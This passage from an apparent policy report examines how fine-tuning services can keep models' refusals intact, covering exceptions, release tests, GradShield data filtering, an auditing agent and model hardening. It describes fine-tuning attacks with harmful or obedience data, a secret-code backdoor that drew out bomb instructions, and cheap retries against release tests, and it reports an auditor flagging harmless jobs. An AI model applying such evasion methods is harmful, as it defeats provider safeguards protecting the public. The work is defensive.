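AWS advises approved customers to start from a checkpoint that has had no safety training, because such a model is easier to adapt. This widens the exception further, since the customer loses trained refusals in every category, not only the approved ones, and depends on AWS's moderation of the model's answers. A provider could narrow the exception by starting from the safety-trained model and leaving the approved category out of the added safety examples. The release test would still cover all other categories.

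An exception also has to apply at every stage. Ayala's organization had permission to change the filters on a deployed model but not the check on its training data, so the permission was useless for fine-tuning. An exception would be just as useless if a provider approved a security company's training data and then rejected the resulting model for giving advice about hacking.

Reviews favor large customers, who have account managers and lawyers. A provider could reduce that advantage by publishing its criteria and a deadline for decisions.

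### What should customers be told?

Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief recommends that providers tell customers a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning and give them the tools to restore those safeguards. Similar reasoning supports disclosing hidden additions, because a customer who doesn't know about added refusals may spend days searching its own data for the cause of odd answers.

Customers have already complained about unexplained changes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported training again on an old dataset with the same seed and settings. The first model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the new one failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer said OpenAI had rejected clean data as unsafe without explaining what was wrong.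 These are the customers' own accounts, and neither thread shows how common such errors are.

A useful notice would state the number of safety examples, the subjects they cover, whether the customer pays for them, and the date of the last change. The provider doesn't have to publish the examples themselves, because honest customers have little use for the exact wording and a hostile customer could train against it. Providers should also say why a model failed. OpenAI does this for its release test by naming the categories that missed their thresholds.

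### Limits across several jobs

OpenAI, like Google, lets customers start a job from a model they have already fine-tuned, so limits have to cover the total as well as each job. A provider could keep a running total for each model and all the models it came from:

$$\text{total training} = \sum_{j} \text{learning rate}_j \times \text{steps}_j$$

The sum covers every job *j* since the original model. It is only a rough measure, because large steps seem to do more damage than the same total movement in small steps.

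A strict limit on total training would penalize customers who update a model every month with new data. After a year, they could reach the limit without ever running an aggressive job. The provider could let them retrain the original model on their combined data, but each update would then cost more than the last.

The release test is easier to extend across jobs, because the provider only has to compare each new model with the original. If it compared each model with the previous one, five increases of two points could each pass and still add up to ten points. Penalties also need to use the original model as their reference, or each job will hold the model near the one the previous job produced.

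### A worked example

In a hypothetical job, an insurance company uploads 10,000 claim reports with summaries in its house style. It asks for three epochs of LoRA training at a learning rate of 0.0004. The provider caps the rate for this model at 0.0001, tells the company, and starts the job.

The provider also adds 300 safety examples, equal to 3% of the company's data. Of these, 200 are harmful requests and 100 are harmless requests that look harmful. The starting model wrote all the answers.

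At a batch size of 32, adding 300 safety examples raises each epoch from 313 steps to 322, which makes training about 3% longer. The provider spreads these examples out instead of shuffling them in at random, so all but 22 of the steps in each epoch include one.

After training, the provider sends 500 harmful requests to both models. The starting model answers 25 of them harmfully (5%), and the fine-tuned model answers 35 (7%). To see how precise these rates are, the provider can use the standard 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* requests:

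$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error for the starting model is about 1.9 percentage points, so its true rate is probably between 3.1% and 6.9%. The margin for the difference between the two models is about 2.9 points, so the observed difference of two points could easily be chance.

The number of requests needed to tell two rates apart is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

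Distinguishing a rate of 5% from a rate of 7% takes about 2,200 requests per model. With that many, the provider would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. If the rates were equal, it would wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time.

If the larger test confirms the increase, the provider could test the checkpoint from the second epoch, shrink the adapter, or briefly train the model on a safety example. It would repeat the test with new requests after any of these changes and check that the summaries are still good. If nothing works, it would block the model, name the categories that failed, and refund the company.

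Testing would add a modest amount of work. If each answer and each training example has about 300 tokens, 2,200 answers come to 660,000 tokens, while training for three epochs on the company's data takes about 9 million. The provider has to test the starting model only once for all its customers.

### Designing the release test

The test can use fewer requests if the provider sends the same ones to both models. Most requests will get the same verdict from both, so only those whose verdicts change help measure the difference. If 3% of verdicts change from safe to harmful and 1% change from harmful to safe, the provider would need about 780 requests to detect the two-point increase, rather than 2,200. This advantage disappears if many verdicts change at random in both directions.

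A small test with a fixed limit will often misclassify models whose true rate of harmful answers is near that limit. If the provider blocks any model that gives more than 25 harmful answers to 500 requests, a model with a true rate of 5% will fail nearly half the time, while one with a true rate of 7% will pass about one time in 20. A customer who trains ten models with a 7% rate has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that fails its test, which is fair to honest customers but also makes repeated attempts cheap. A provider could keep this policy but require a larger test after each failure.

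Enforcing a separate limit for each kind of harm takes even more requests. OpenAI has 13 categories, each with its own threshold, and doesn't say how many requests it uses. If a provider divided 500 requests evenly among 13 categories, each would get about 38. Two harmful answers out of 38 is a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 18%. If each category had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of failing at least one would be about 23%, assuming the errors are independent.

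The variation between training seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured matters less for a release test than for research, because the provider only has to judge the particular model it might release. The provider should test that model in the languages and with the system prompts that customers will use. For the insurance company, the test should include harmful requests hidden inside claim reports, which the added safety examples may not cover, and harmless requests that look harmful, to check for over-refusal.

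### Filtering the customer's data

None of these settings can reliably stop a malicious customer, who can write examples that weaken refusals within any limits that still allow the model to learn. Providers therefore need additional measures, some of which also help preserve safety behavior when the training data is harmless.

A filter can remove the examples that do the most damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose training on all of the customer's data first and testing the result. If the model passes, the customer gets it unchanged. If it fails, the provider scores each example *z* by how much training on it would weaken refusals:

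$$\text{score}(z) = g\!\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, z)\right) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

*L* is the training loss on the example, and *g* converts the gradient of *L* into the optimizer's update. *S* measures how strongly the starting model prefers "I" to "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. A high score means training on the example would push the model toward "Sure". The provider removes the highest-scoring examples, trains again from the starting model and repeats the test.

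Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples of summarizing conversations, plus 100 other examples that were either openly harmful or designed to make the model obedient. They measured how often the model gave harmful responses and scored its summaries from 0 to 1.

| Method | Openly harmful examples | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98% / 0.53 | 75% / 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% / 0.54 | 29% / 0.52 |
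| Added safety examples | 93% / 0.52 | 8% / 0.51 |
| GradShield | 1% / 0.53 | 1% / 0.51 |

Adding safety examples worked well against the obedience data but had almost no effect against openly harmful data. GradShield worked against both. When half of the training data was harmful, it needed a second round of filtering to cut the rate from 26% to 1%. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds.

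Scoring the data takes about as long as one epoch, which Hu and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead for a four-epoch job, but that figure excludes the second training run. A four-epoch job that fails the first test would need up to nine epochs' worth of computing in total, although jobs that pass need almost no extra computing.

The experiments leave out the case an honest customer would face, in which a harmless dataset fails the test. Such a dataset might have no distinct group of bad examples to remove. If the customer is training a content classifier, the highest-scoring examples might also be the ones the classifier most needs. The score also depends on refusals that start with "I", so it may work poorly for models that give partial answers. Filtering also requires the provider to process all of the customer's data, which Stanford HAI lists as a possible privacy drawback.

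### Auditing suspicious jobs

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question the model before and after training, and adapt its safety tests to what it finds. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. In one case, it worked out a secret code from three training examples, then used that code to ask the fine-tuned model for bomb instructions and got them.

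They tested the agent on eight kinds of attack and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. When it could only run a standard set of harmful requests, it caught 19.4%, which suggests that a fixed release test would miss most attacks. A basic audit cost about $1, and audits that use more tools cost more. The training cost $120 on average.

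Even a 1% false alarm rate would burden a large service. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are hostile. The agent would catch about 56 of them and also flag about 1,000 jobs from honest customers, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models.

The agent often gave high risk scores to harmless jobs. It flagged a dataset on proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for medical misinformation, and it sometimes gave the Kashmiri model a high score too. Harmless training can weaken refusals slightly, and the agent sometimes detected this, but Egler and colleagues still counted these warnings as false alarms because the customer had done nothing wrong. They say subtle accidental damage remains difficult to handle. A provider could respond to a high score with more testing or a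 repair, and block the customer only if there is evidence of harmful intent.

### Hardening the model beforehand

A provider can also try to make the starting model more resistant before any customer trains it. This requires no access to customer data and leaves the service unchanged. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two such methods. One, called Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. The other, Booster, simulates a harmful training step and changes the safety update to

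$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

Here $g_s$ is the ordinary safety gradient, and $g_h$ and $\tilde{g}_h$ are the gradients on harmful data before and after the simulated step. The difference between $g_h$ and $\tilde{g}_h$ reflects how quickly harmful training would make progress, and λ sets how strongly the method counteracts that progress. The combined method takes about four times as much computing per step as ordinary safety training, but the provider runs it only once for each starting model rather than for every customer.

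The evidence for hardening the model is weak. Akram and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with ten prompts and one training run per method. After an attack, the model hardened with Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, refusing five of the ten prompts. Hardening also made little difference in a test with harmless training data. Zhang and colleagues found that after training on database queries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful response rate of 14.6% with Vaccine and 15.4% without it.

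### Repairing the model afterward

Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains the finished model on a single refusal, is easier to add to a service because it takes one or two minutes and doesn't require the provider to identify which examples caused the damage. It also worked after a deliberate attack. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful response rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the repair lowered it to 0.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair barely changed scores for general knowledge and conversation.

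A provider could repair every model or only those that fail the release test. Repairing only the failures would avoid making most customers' models more cautious. The provider would have to repeat the repair if a customer trained the model again, and prevent customers from deploying checkpoints saved before the repair.

Customers with an approved exception would need a different version. For example, if a provider had agreed to remove refusals about security checks for a security company, training on such a refusal could bring them back.
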